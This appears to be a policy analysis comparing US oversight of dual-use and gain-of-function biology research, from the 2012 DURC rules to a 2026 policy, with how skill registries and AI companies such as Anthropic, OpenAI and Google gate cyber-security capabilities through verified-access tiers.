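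The Dutch government used export law instead, and told Fouchier he needed a licence to publish. He applied under protest and received it in April 2012. *Science* published the paper in June.

Countries that coordinate export controls on biological weapons exempt public information and "basic scientific research", which they define as work not mainly directed at a specific practical aim. Neither exemption clearly covered Fouchier's paper. It wasn't public yet, and *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* quotes his aim as "to make a virus that is transmissible". The Dutch government required permission for publication itself, whereas under the US rules on hacking tools, an author can generally take a file out of export control by posting it.

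### Fifteen agents, seven effects and a judgment

The US government issued the *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* on 29 March 2012, the day the board began its second review of the papers. It required federal agencies to examine the biology research they funded or conducted. A second policy, released in September 2014 and effective a year later, gave universities and other research institutions a similar duty. The government has since moved away from this list-based approach in policies issued in 2024 and 2026.

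Reviewers ask three questions in order and stop at the first "no".

1. **Does the work directly involve one of 15 listed agents?** They include the smallpox and Ebola viruses, highly pathogenic bird flu and botulinum toxin.
2. **Does it produce, aim to produce, or seem reasonably likely to produce one of seven effects?** These are making an agent more harmful, defeating immunity or a vaccine, resisting treatment or evading detection, making an agent more stable or easier to spread, changing which hosts it infects, making a population more susceptible, and recreating an extinct agent.
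3. **Does it meet the definition of dual-use research of concern (DURC)?** It does if, on current understanding, reviewers can reasonably anticipate that someone could directly misuse the results, creating "a significant threat with broad potential consequences" for health, agriculture, the environment or national security.

Only the last question requires a broad judgment about misuse. The word "directly" excludes results that no one could misuse without much more research. The board's 2007 definition referred only to "a threat", and the government later raised the threshold to a "significant" threat with "broad potential consequences".

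The list makes the first question easy to answer but leaves gaps. The policies exclude officially recognised weakened strains, work that uses only an agent's genes, and computer modelling. When the White House science office (OSTP) asked for comments on the 2014 policy, one respondent suggested dropping the list and reviewing any research that might have one of the seven effects. OSTP's *Notice Response to Comments and Notice of Final Action* (2014) explains that the office kept the narrower scope because many institutions had never done such reviews.

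### Why good intentions don't settle the question

Reviewers identify DURC by the effects the research could have, whatever the scientist intends, and they start by assuming that the research is legitimate. Fouchier said he wanted countries to recognise dangerous mutations early and stamp out outbreaks. That was a reason to value his work, but it didn't make his methods any less useful to someone who wanted to misuse them. He also argued that terrorists had much easier options than modifying H5N1, which is relevant to the classification because it concerns how likely misuse is.

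*A Case Study Approach to the Institutional DURC Oversight Policy* (2015), a training exercise by NIH and HHS ASPR, follows a fictional scientist, Dr Jameson, who studies the bacterium that causes tularaemia, hoping to find new treatments. He begins with a weakened strain, which the policy doesn't cover. When he switches to a virulent strain, his university has to review the project but finds none of the seven effects. A year later he proposes new experiments that might help the bacterium escape the immune system. The reviewers classify the work as DURC because of these experiments, although its purpose is still medical.

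Purpose does matter at two points. The effect concerning immunity and vaccines applies only if the work lacks a clinical or agricultural justification. Reviewers consider the expected benefits only after classifying the research, when they decide how it should proceed.

### Who sits on the review body

Each institution covered by the 2014 policy needs a review body of at least five people. It can set up a new committee, use its existing laboratory safety committee, or rely on an outside body, including a commercial one. The members need enough scientific range to judge the institution's work and some knowledge of government policy, risk assessment, safety and security. Anyone involved in the project or with a direct financial interest in it must step aside, except to answer questions.

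Dr Jameson's fictional university appoints an immunologist, a microbiologist, a neurologist, the biological safety officer and the director of research compliance to its review committee. None is a security specialist. NIH's companion guide, *Tools for the Identification, Assessment, Management, and Responsible Communication of Dual Use* (2014), states that members need not be experts in national security because scientists can judge how readily someone could misuse a result.

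That is reasonable for technical questions, such as whether a method needs rare equipment. Scientists are less well placed to judge who might want to misuse it. NIH also warns that reviewers may be more used to assessing the benefits of research than its risks, so its guide has more detailed questions about risk. An institution reviewing its own grant-funded research also has a financial reason to let it continue, which could bias the review, and the guide doesn't address this.

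### One experiment, step by step

The companion guide divides the review into six steps. NIH's *Implementation of the U.S. Government Policy for Institutional Oversight of Life Sciences* (2014) includes a worked example in which a team wants to study a newly discovered form of botulinum toxin. Existing methods yield too little of it, so the team has developed a way to produce larger amounts in a more stable form.

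**Step 1: the agent.** Botulinum toxin is on the list in any quantity, so the lead scientist refers the project to the review body.

In step 2, the scientist identifies two of the seven effects, because the modified toxin would be both more harmful and more stable. He also considers whether the work might accidentally create a new toxin-producing strain, but thinks this too unlikely to count as "reasonably anticipated". The reviewers agree, and add that the project would probably show how to make enough toxin to use against a population and that nobody has fully tested existing treatments against the modified toxin.

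In the third step, the reviewers classify the research as DURC if they conclude that someone could directly misuse the results to cause serious and widespread harm. The institution then has 30 days to tell the agency that funds the work.

**Step 4: the benefits.** The research could lead to better treatments for botulism and to other medicines based on the toxin.

In step 5, reviewers weigh the risks against the benefits. The guide calls this potentially the hardest step and offers no formula. It cautions that the word "weighing" misleads, because it implies that people can measure risks and benefits on the same scale. Reviewers discuss whether the beneficial or the harmful use is more likely to come first, who would benefit and who would bear the risk, and they express their conclusions in phrases such as "highly likely" or "with great difficulty". The worked example reports that the reviewers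 assessed the risks and benefits but doesn't give their reasoning.

**Step 6 is the mitigation plan.** The project goes ahead on several conditions. Staff must have up-to-date DURC training, and the team must test the toxins against the available antitoxin. Before announcing any results, the scientist must meet the institution's head of research communications to discuss what to share, when and where. The funding agency reviews every manuscript before publication, and the review body revisits the plan each year.

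The institution has 90 days from the DURC decision to submit a draft plan, and the agency should finalise it within another 60. The affected work can't begin until the agency approves the plan, so the process can delay an experiment by about five months.

Another of NIH's examples involves a drug company that must test how easily bacteria become resistant to its new antibiotic. The tests could create strains that also resist existing drugs, which is one of the seven effects. But the reviewers decide that the work isn't DURC, because other drugs would probably still work and the company plans to destroy the resistant strains without studying or widely sharing them. They ask the company's scientist to come back if she decides to study the strains further or publish information about them. The classification therefore depends partly on what the laboratory will do with its results.

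### What a mitigation plan can require

A plan can change the experiment, for example by using a weakened strain, or it can add security measures and more frequent reviews. Dr Jameson's reviewers let him test his altered bacteria on cells but require him to report the results before he uses animals.

A plan can also affect publication. Reviewers may ask the scientist to delay a paper, choose a different venue, include information about treatments, or leave out details. If these measures aren't enough, the 2012 policy lets an agency ask for voluntary redaction, consider classifying the research, or withdraw its funding. NIH expected the vast majority of DURC to go ahead and be made public, and described restrictions on communication as rare exceptions.

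Redaction seems to have been very rare. The White House science office told the National Academies in June 2017 that no agency had reported using it in a DURC mitigation plan since the 2012 policy began. The bird-flu dispute may have discouraged agencies from trying it, or the milder measures may have been enough.

### How often reviewers found DURC

The most detailed published counts of flagged work come from journals and research funders and predate the 2014 policy. According to Rappert, editors at the American Society for Microbiology's journals sent three of 16,000 submitted manuscripts for extra security review. Nature's publisher identified 28 papers with dual-use potential among 74,000 biology submissions between 2005 and 2008, or about one in 2,600, and rejected none for that reason. The Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, flagged two grant applications between 2009 and early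 2014 and turned both down on scientific grounds.

Rappert finds these numbers surprisingly low, because the US government had spent billions of dollars on biodefence research after 2001, much of it on the kind of work most likely to raise concern. Perhaps very few experiments are dangerous enough to flag. But several scientific bodies had argued that researchers knew little about how others could misuse their work, so some risky papers may have gone unnoticed. The counts don't show which explanation is right, because nobody independently checked the papers that editors passed.

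Data from the later policies cover mainly the first question. *High Risk Research* (2026), by Congress's audit office, GAO, reports that NIH supported roughly 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the listed agents between December 2017 and June 2024. The health department reports to the White House on the projects that reviewers judged to be DURC, but it doesn't publish the results. Two of its smaller research funders told GAO they had funded no such work as of December 2024. GAO recommended publishing more about the reviews, and the department neither agreed nor disagreed.

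### How consistently reviewers judged

Even less data has been published on consistency. Some people who commented on the 2014 policy predicted that standards would vary considerably between institutions, and that some institutions would lack the expertise to recognise DURC. Outsiders can't easily test these predictions while the decisions remain unpublished. The scientist and the reviewers always agree about the seven effects in NIH's worked examples, but NIH wrote those examples to teach the procedure, so they don't show how often scientists and reviewers agree in practice.

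The bird-flu votes give limited evidence of how much reviewers disagreed. The board's first vote on Fouchier's paper was unanimous, but its March vote split 12 to 6. The paper had changed between the votes, so the reversal doesn't show that members were inconsistent. But all 18 people who voted in March had the same manuscript and briefings, and they still disagreed. The case was unusually hard, so disagreement was probably less common in routine reviews.

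The training exercise shows how two careful committees might disagree. Dr Jameson says existing antibiotics should still kill his altered bacteria, but nobody knows how well they would work against a much more virulent strain. After a long debate, his reviewers decide that they have no evidence of a problem and treat the existing drugs as sufficient. Another committee could ask for tests first. Participants in the exercise are invited to say whether they agree with the DURC decision and to explain any differences.

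### Using the questions on a skill

Many of the companion guide's questions about risk would work for a skill on a registry, because a reviewer could answer most of them from the skill and public information about its target.

| What biology reviewers ask | What a registry could check |
| --- | --- |
| Is the information new, or does it combine known facts in a new way? | Whether the skill goes beyond public manuals or joins separate techniques into a complete attack |
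| How much expertise and equipment would misuse take? | Whether an agent could follow it for a novice, using common software |
| Could someone misuse it directly? | Whether it includes working scripts or only explains an idea |
| How soon could someone misuse it? | Whether many systems still have the flaw |
| How many people could it harm? | Whether it targets one obscure program or software that hospitals depend on |
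| Do countermeasures exist? | Whether defenders can install a patch or detect the attack |

The question about combining known facts is especially useful for classifying skills. NIH considers widely available information less worrying, but says research may be of greater concern if it "consolidates information in novel ways". By that standard, a registry could list a skill that explains one familiar technique and look more closely at one that organises twenty familiar techniques into an automated campaign. The usual defence, that everything in the skill is already public, would count in its favour but would not be decisive.

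The threshold would also spare most penetration testers close review. A skill for guessing passwords can cause real harm, but it would rarely pose a "significant threat with broad potential consequences" the way a more transmissible flu virus does. A registry that copied the definition would reserve close review for a few extreme skills, such as one for disabling power stations. It would need another rule to cover the many skills that criminals use for ordinary theft.

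Registries could borrow some of the milder remedies. A moderator could ask an author to remove a ready-made script, delay publication until a patch is available, or publish the skill with advice on detecting the attack. A registry could also require authors to resubmit a skill after adding a new attack method, just as Dr Jameson has to return to the committee when his experiments change.

### What depends on funding and an employer

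The DURC procedure works partly because the government pays for the research, and an institution that breaks the rules can lose federal money. Institutions that receive any federal funding for life sciences must review all their work with the listed agents, including projects with other funding. Institutions without such funding are exempt, although the government encourages them to follow the policy. An independent skill author has no grant to lose, and the worst penalty a registry can impose is to close the author's account.

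An employer matters because it can review research before the results exist. Its committee knows who the scientist is, reads the plans and can ask for changes while they are still easy to make. A registry usually receives a skill only after the author has finished it, and the author may already have posted it elsewhere. A security company that publishes its own library could come closer to the biology model by having colleagues review each skill before release. Independent authors would need an outside committee, and anonymous ones might have to identify themselves to it.

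Laboratories also have physical controls that registries lack. Someone who reads a paper about a dangerous virus still needs the virus, and US law requires background checks and secure facilities for people who work with the listed pathogens and toxins. Using many attack skills requires only an ordinary computer, an AI agent and a target. Controlling the text therefore matters more for skills, even though it is harder.

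Review by committee would also take a lot of time at the scale of a registry. Jiang and colleagues classified 1,134 skills on two registries as cyber attacks. If five reviewers each spent an hour on every skill, the work would take 5,670 hours, or about a year of full-time work for three people, not counting updates. A registry would first need something like the list of 15 agents to limit which skills the committee reviews. Such a list is harder to write for software because routine tests and serious attacks use the same password tools and network scanners.

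## From a list of pathogens to a general risk standard, 2014 to 2026

US reviewers had a list of dangerous agents from 2012 until July 2026, when the government replaced it with a general standard. Federal agencies may no longer fund research on any microbe or biological toxin if the work would make it more dangerous in certain ways and could seriously harm society.

A list is predictable because a scientist can compare her microbe with 15 names in a minute and know whether she needs a review. But a list covers only the dangers its writers already have in mind. The DURC list contained no coronavirus, so those rules didn't require a review of an experiment that might help one spread.

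A general standard describes the danger instead of naming the things that pose it, so it can cover a virus that nobody has discovered yet. But a scientist has to judge whether the description fits her experiment, and a reviewer may disagree. ClawHub's rules for skills combine both approaches, naming some techniques, such as bypassing a login, and also excluding anything made mainly for abuse. A new method of attack would not be on the list. The general rule could cover it, but leaves an honest tester unsure whether a skill is allowed.

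### The rules from 2014 to 2025

*Gain-of-function* research gives an organism new or stronger properties, as the bird-flu experiments did. In October 2014, after safety incidents at government laboratories, the U.S. Government stopped new funding for some of this research on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. The pause combined this short list of viruses with a prediction about each experiment. It applied if people could reasonably anticipate that the experiment would make the virus more harmful to mammals or better at spreading between them.

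NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) ended the pause after 38 months. By then the health department had adopted a framework for reviewing research on "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens", germs that could cause a pandemic and that an experiment might make worse. Whether research needed review depended on how dangerous the germ could be, whatever its name. The public radio station WFDD (2023) reported that by January 2023 only three lines of research, all on influenza, had received this extra review.

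Even without a list, the framework could miss a new danger, because its criteria suited diseases like Ebola better than Covid. Covid kills a much smaller share of the people it infects than Ebola does, but it infects so many that it did far more damage. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported that the government's biosecurity advisers wanted to extend reviews beyond pathogens with a high fatality rate.

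The government issued a longer list in May 2024, as part of a single policy that covered both DURC and pandemic pathogens. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reported that more studies would need special review, though fewer than under a proposal from the year before. The policy offered only voluntary guidance on computer modelling and on other agents that infect people. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025.

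President Trump signed an executive order against "dangerous" gain-of-function research the day before. NIH (2025) then announced that it would end support for such projects in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight, and suspend the others. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported that several experts thought the order's wording was vague and too broad.

NIH's staff and leaders soon disagreed about how to apply the order. Staff at its infectious-disease institute listed the projects that might fit the definition, then removed those they judged not dangerous. In a statement reposted in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, NIH called that assessment inappropriate and said its deputy director had ordered the staff to submit the full list for a pause. A general standard depends on expert judgement, but here NIH's leaders stopped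 projects before anyone had finished judging them.

NIH paused 40 projects in 2025, about half of them involving tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in *Science*. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and responds to antibiotics, so scientists don't usually expect it to cause a dangerous new outbreak. Other paused projects studied antibodies and didn't use pathogens directly. The Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and HIV, objected that the suspended awards had all passed peer review and complied with existing rules on biological hazards.

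### Two categories and seven outcomes

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026 and released on 28 July, replaces the DURC rules, the 2017 framework and the 2024 policy. It restricts two categories of federally funded research.

Work with a biological agent is *dangerous gain-of-function research* (DGOF) if it seeks, achieves or has "a substantial risk of achieving" at least one of seven outcomes and could have "significant negative societal consequences".

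The seven outcomes, such as making an agent more harmful, easier to spread or resistant to treatment, nearly match the seven effects in the DURC rules. The policy also counts creating *mirror organisms*, microbes built from mirror images of natural molecules, as making an agent more harmful. It drops the DURC exception for work on immunity and vaccines that has a clinical or agricultural justification.

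Reviewers now ask what the research could lead to, such as a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system, instead of first checking for a listed agent. The definition covers accidents as well as misuse.

The table shows how the change could affect some projects that seek federal funding.

| Project | DURC rules of 2012 and 2014 | 2026 policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Making a newly found coronavirus spread more easily | Not covered, because the virus isn't listed | Banned if it could cause serious harm to society |
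| Making botulinum toxin more stable, to develop medicines | Allowed with conditions in NIH's worked example | Apparently banned if reviewers still think someone could use it against a population |
| Breeding drug-resistant tuberculosis bacteria to test a new antibiotic | Not covered, because the bacterium isn't listed | Unclear, because resistance is on the list of outcomes but the harm may be limited |

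The botulinum case changes the most in practice, because DURC reviewers could allow dangerous work with conditions, but DGOF research can't get federal money at all. Under a footnote, reviewers should weigh the benefits of developing medical countermeasures against the possible harm, and the government says elsewhere that it isn't prohibiting essential medical products. But the definition has no medical exception, so it is hard to tell how much a good medical reason would help.

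*International research of concern* covers two kinds of research. The first, which agencies may not fund, is research in countries of concern or research abroad by institutions or individuals of concern. The second is potentially threatening research in countries with inadequate oversight, which agencies can fund only after assessing the risk and the institution's ability to manage it. Officials must list the countries, institutions and people of concern and review the list at least once a year. This list is an end-user test because it restricts funding according to who does the research and where. The government has dropped its earlier list of pathogens.

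Purely computational research is exempt from the ban unless it involves someone on that list. A scientist may develop software for designing new biological agents and use it to design one. The policy applies once a funding proposal includes plans to create or modify the agent in a laboratory. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* reports that the government hasn't banned work that combines biology and AI, but will set up a group to monitor it.

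That boundary makes sense if turning a design into harm requires a laboratory. It would be a poor model for attack skills, because an agent can go from reading instructions to attacking a computer in seconds.

### The review route and the penalties

*Potential DGOF research* falls between banned and ordinary research. It "could potentially" lead to one of the seven outcomes and to serious harm. A project in this group goes through five steps.

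1. The lead scientist decides whether the project might be DGOF or potential DGOF and confirms the answer in writing. The university certifies the application.
2. If the answer is yes, the scientist and a university committee of at least five experts analyse the risks and benefits before applying.
3. If an agency is interested in funding the project, they write a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risk.
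4. A new independent body, which serves all federal agencies, checks that the project isn't DGOF. It should make a recommendation within 90 days, or 30 in urgent cases.
5. The agency decides. If it funds the project, the university committee checks at least once a year that the scientist is following the plan.

A scientist whose results start to look like DGOF must stop at once and report it within 24 hours.

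A single review body should be more consistent than hundreds of university committees, and its members' names will be public. It must publish an annual report on its recommendations, which partly provides the openness that Congress's audit office asked for. The university and the scientist still decide which projects to send it, but the agency can add ones they missed.

They may find that decision difficult. Research is DGOF if it has a "substantial risk" of a listed outcome. Potential DGOF needs only a "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes outcomes that experts consider possible but highly unlikely. If experts put the chance at 10%, the project clearly needs review, but it could also be banned, because the policy doesn't define "substantial". The American Society for Microbiology (ASM 2026) called the distinction ambiguous. The definitions are also inconsistent, because potential DGOF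 research is allowed after review, but under the definition of a risk plan, the plan isn't a way to allow such research.

A scientist or university that breaks the rules can lose current federal funding and be ineligible for new life-sciences funding for up to five years. This can happen even to a scientist who honestly fails to recognise that an experiment has become DGOF.

Suppose a scientist cares only about lost time and ignores the paperwork. She would lose about three months to review if she declared a project, and could lose five years for a violation. Declaring then makes sense for any project with more than a 5% chance (3 months divided by 60) of being treated as a violation if she stays silent. She could also choose a different experiment, which avoids both losses and leaves no record in the review system.

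### Evidence of deterred research

Halted grants are the best-documented effect because officials can name them. NIH first identified 18 projects that might fall under the 2014 pause, and ASPR, the health department's preparedness office, warned that the number could change as scientists explained their experiments. Discover later put the number at 21 and reported that some influenza and MERS studies were still waiting after the pause had ended.

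These projects lost time because the government stopped paying for them, which isn't a chilling effect. Nobody counted the scientists who saw the pause and never applied. For the same reason, it's unclear why there were only three reviews under the 2017 framework. Very little research may have met the criteria, or scientists may have avoided proposing work that did.

The 2025 suspensions are stronger evidence that a vague standard can stop the wrong work. About 20 of the 40 paused projects concerned a treatable disease that spreads slowly. Still, this happened largely because NIH paused everything on the first list, and a more careful agency could have applied the same standard to fewer projects.

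Changes in research output could show some of the deterrence that doesn't appear in grant records. In 2001 and 2002, Congress passed laws, separate from the later DURC rules, that tightened control over dangerous pathogens. The number of papers could have risen afterwards even if the laws drove some scientists away, because government spending on biodefence also rose sharply. It would be fairer to compare papers per dollar, and to compare the regulated pathogens with similar microbes that the laws didn't cover.

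In *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives*, Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025) analysed a two-day workshop in October 2024 with 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers. Participants supported the aims of the 2024 policy but found its terms unclear. One said that the people responsible for the policy "literally don't know how to apply this". Another worried that two institutions would read the same rules in opposite ways.

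This policy still had a list, which shows that a list doesn't make a rule clear if the terms around it are vague. The workshop is weaker evidence of deterrence because the organisers invited people through professional networks, most of the discussion was about running the system, and the policy hadn't taken effect. Some participants feared that research would move to places with less oversight, but that was a prediction.

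Most of the evidence on the 2026 policy is also prediction. In *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, Reardon (2026) quotes Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, who thinks the government intended "to put a chill on all kinds of research" related to infectious disease. Gronvall also points out that scientists do experiments because they often can't predict the results.

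Her criticism carries some weight because she doesn't object to every new rule. She told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that she was cautiously optimistic about that year's policy and thought its drafters wanted to avoid a chilling effect. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist, has long campaigned for stricter controls, but even he thinks the 2026 policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive", depending on how officials apply it.

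ASM predicts that the broad definitions and high penalties will stop useful work on infectious disease. It represents microbiologists, who depend on this funding, so it has an interest in a narrow rule. Some other critics overstate what the government has banned. In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), Shahbaz Salehi, who directs infection prevention at a California hospital, criticised "completely ending funding for gain-of-function studies". The ban covers only gain-of-function work that meets the definition of dangerous, though a cautious university might act as if it covered more.

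Much depends on the detailed guidance that agencies must publish, but the policy gives two deadlines for it, 120 days in one part and 180 days in another. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* gives mid-November as the expected start of the rules. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps the flagged projects paused until NIH's own requirements are ready, so the delay already harms those laboratories, whatever the final rules are.

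### Telling wanted deterrence from unwanted deterrence

The policy is meant to deter some research. Nextgov reports that NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, defended it by arguing that some categories of research are "too risky to pursue". If a laboratory drops a plan to make a deadly flu virus spread through the air, the policy has worked, even if a useful paper is never published as a result. ASPR's official summary, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), states that the government does not intend to impede basic or applied research.

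Many critics could accept that aim. In testimony to a Senate committee, Parker (2024) supported tighter oversight of a small group of especially dangerous experiments and praised the committee for sparing most other research. The disagreement is about how much harmless work the 2026 wording will stop along with dangerous work.

A fall in the number of projects doesn't show whether the government meant to stop the experiments that scientists dropped. To find out, universities could ask laboratories every year, in confidence, which plans they dropped because of the policy, and outside experts could classify each one under the policy's definitions. If scientists reported 100 dropped plans and the experts judged that only 10 were DGOF, the policy would have deterred 90 experiments that the government was willing to consider funding.

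The experts should also write down clear examples before they see any answers. Otherwise they might decide that an experiment was dangerous because a scientist had been worried enough to drop it.

Comparing changes across research fields would help show what the policy affects. If proposals to make flu viruses more transmissible fell sharply while tuberculosis research held steady, the policy would probably be affecting mainly the research it targets. Similar falls in both would suggest that scientists were avoiding infectious disease in general. Funding cuts could also cause both to fall, so researchers would need to compare these fields with others that had similar budgets but didn't study pathogens.

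The review body could collect some of this evidence itself. It may audit up to 25% of the declarations that a project is neither DGOF nor potential DGOF, which could reveal dangerous work that scientists failed to declare. The policy includes no similar check for excessive caution, but the body could publish the share of projects it cleared without asking for changes. A high share would suggest that scientists were sending harmless work for review to protect themselves, delaying each project by up to three months.

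Work dropped from federal grants may also continue elsewhere. The 2026 ban covers federal funding, and private laboratories that receive none are only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar reviews. If a scientist moves a dangerous flu experiment to such a laboratory, the ban may have made the experiment less safe, but researchers who surveyed only federal grants would wrongly count it as stopped.

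Adding a list of what is allowed can reduce unwanted deterrence. The workshop participants had asked for practical examples, and agencies could publish some with their guidance, such as routine tests of drug resistance in bacteria that other drugs can still kill. Scientists doing that work would know it is allowed, while the general standard would still cover new dangers. A skill registry could likewise publish examples of penetration-testing skills it accepts and explain why. Authors of similar skills would have less to guess about, though a criminal could also copy the accepted format.

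## Verified access to cyber capabilities at AI companies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google restrict what their models will do in security work, then relax some of the restrictions for customers they have verified. A registry may list an attack skill, but the skill will do little for an unverified user if the model refuses to carry out the steps it describes, while a verified user can get much further with the same file.

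### What the usage policies ban

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans eight activities under a heading about compromising computer systems without authorisation. Anthropic introduced a section of this kind in September 2025 (Anthropic, 2025), and ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to company policies, dates the current version to 12 November 2026.

Six of the eight bans, including those on exploiting flaws and getting past login systems, apply only to work without permission. The bans on creating malware and building denial-of-service tools have no such condition. But a paragraph at the end exempts lawful research, testing and tool development from all eight bans if the user owns the system, has the owner's permission to test it, or may test it under a bug bounty programme.

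The CISPA count used a definition of harmful skills with no such exemption for bypassing security controls, so some of the 1,134 cyber-attack skills it counted probably describe work that Anthropic's current policy permits.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, address cyber activity in one line. They ban damaging or breaking into other people's systems, including "malicious or abusive cyber activity", and don't mention authorised testing. Customers in OpenAI's security programme must also accept a separate Cyber Abuse Policy, which bars dual-use work done "with malicious intent, without proper authorization, or in excess of granted authorization". Under the last condition, a tester with permission to attack only a client's website may not attack the payroll server behind it.

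Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans content that facilitates phishing or malware. Penetration testers often send fake phishing emails to a client's staff, but the policy has no clause about such tests. Testers would have to rely on a general exception for cases where substantial public benefits outweigh the harm.

None of these general policies requires proof of permission. The companies check customers through their access programmes and run separate safeguards that block risky requests. Anthropic notes that a blocked request doesn't by itself mean the user has broken the policy. A tester can therefore follow the rules and still have requests blocked.

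### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has three levels. *Defense Access* covers work such as malware analysis and confirming that a reported flaw is real. *Red Team Access* adds authorised penetration testing and exploit development. *Specialized Access* is for testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. Anthropic reviews applications for this level with the US government.

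Individuals can apply only for Defense Access. They show a government photo ID, may have to take a live selfie, and describe their security work. Organisations that want Red Team Access need more evidence. An established testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation, or with recent credit in the firm's name for finding a flaw in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. A smaller firm without such proof needs all of the following:

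- a business registration at least one year old
- public information about its testing services
- at least two testers with offensive-security certificates
- a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months

Unless their new company earns its own credential, two certified testers who leave their employer to start it might have to wait a year for Red Team Access, even if they are as skilled as before. Anthropic uses the firm's history as evidence of honesty, much as the US export rules treat a buyer's industry as a sign of lawful use.

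Red Team Access alone doesn't cover client work. A penetration-testing firm needs a second approval for that, usually as a "managed service" in which its staff operate the model and clients receive only finished reports. Anthropic aims to decide those applications in about a week.

Most of this evidence concerns the applicant. In-house attack teams need advance approval for each test, but Anthropic doesn't ask them to submit it. It therefore checks who the users are and largely takes their word about the targets. By default it also keeps their data, so it can look for misuse afterwards and apply an end-use test to what people have actually done.

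The programme requires organisations to protect their accounts, because a criminal who took over an approved tester's account would gain the tester's access. For Red Team Access, the requirements include phishing-resistant logins, company-controlled devices and background checks, and at most 75 people per organisation can use it.

In every tier, Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with a stated malicious purpose. Anthropic (2026) told a customer in September that ransomware development would stay blocked whatever the customer's verification status. Some companies pay testers to check whether a website can withstand a denial-of-service attack. The exemption in Anthropic's usage policy seems to permit such tests with the owner's consent, but the verification programme doesn't.

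### OpenAI's Daybreak and Google's Fairwind

OpenAI calls its programme Daybreak. The Blue level is for defensive work such as malware analysis and checking patches, while Red covers penetration testing and exploit development. Individuals can apply for Blue but not for Red, although OpenAI has made some exceptions. Individual applicants must be at least 18, have a paid plan, verify their identity and sign in with a physical security key.

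The access level also determines which models refuse less often. Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, for example, but GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless the customer has Red. Red also gives access to GPT-5.6 Cyber, a specialised model, but GPT-6 Cyber requires a further approval. Independent researchers therefore get reduced refusals mainly on older models.

Approval has no effect until someone switches Daybreak on. In the app for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, Daybreak is off by default and the user turns it on for particular requests. This precaution is useful with skills because the standard safeguards still apply to an attack skill that a verified tester installs by mistake while doing ordinary programming.

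OpenAI bars customers from sharing their access with outsiders. If use of the approved access breaks the terms and a third party brings a claim against OpenAI over it, OpenAI's access addendum also requires the customer to cover the claim, and the usual limits on the customer's liability don't apply. This gives companies a financial reason to supervise their testers.

Google's programme is more selective about the kind of organisation it accepts. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) announced the Fairwind Program on 2 September with more than 650 partners. Governments, operators of essential services and major technology platforms have priority for Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, a model for finding and fixing flaws. TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026) reported that, six weeks earlier, Google had published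 no selection criteria for the previous version.

Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* describes background checks on each organisation's security history and "record of ethical operations". Partners may carry out authorised attack simulations, reverse engineering and malware analysis for defence or academic research. They may give access only to their internal security teams and must track how those employees use it.

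The table shows the most that some typical applicants could hope for.

| Applicant | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent bug hunter | Defense Access | Daybreak Blue | Fairwind is for organisations |
| Established penetration-testing firm | Red Team Access, with separate approval for client work | Daybreak Red | Fairwind, if Google accepts the firm |
| Hospital group's security team | Defense Access, or Red Team Access if it has its own attack team | Daybreak Blue or Red | Fairwind, as a priority applicant |

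### Claude Mythos Preview and the end-user test

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking ability, only to organisations it had selected, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft (Nolan, 2026). This was a simple end-user test. The selected organisations could use the model to search their own software for flaws, but no other organisation could use it, even for harmless work.

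Project Glasswing began with about 50 partners. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June and announced that about 150 more organisations would join. This is good evidence that the chosen partners used the model for defence, but we can infer little from it about whether they were the right partners, since nobody knows what the excluded organisations would have found.

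The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American banks and power plants, had no access two weeks after the launch, although some other government agencies did. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) attributes this to two unnamed sources. An end-user test depends on a good list of approved users, and a list drawn up quickly can leave out obvious defenders.

Anthropic later relaxed the test. In August, it made the successor model available through a security product and announced plans to expand the verification programme (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). Since October, every tier of that programme has included Mythos models, so an individual researcher with Defense Access can now use one. The model's safeguards still depend on the tier, so the researcher doesn't get the same access as a penetration-testing firm.

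### Claude Fable 5 and the content test

On 9 June, Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. It gave selected defenders Claude Mythos 5, with its cyber safeguards lifted, and released Claude Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards. Fable's safeguards evaluate the content of each exchange, regardless of who the user is. This comes closest to an effects test because it is based on what an answer could enable.

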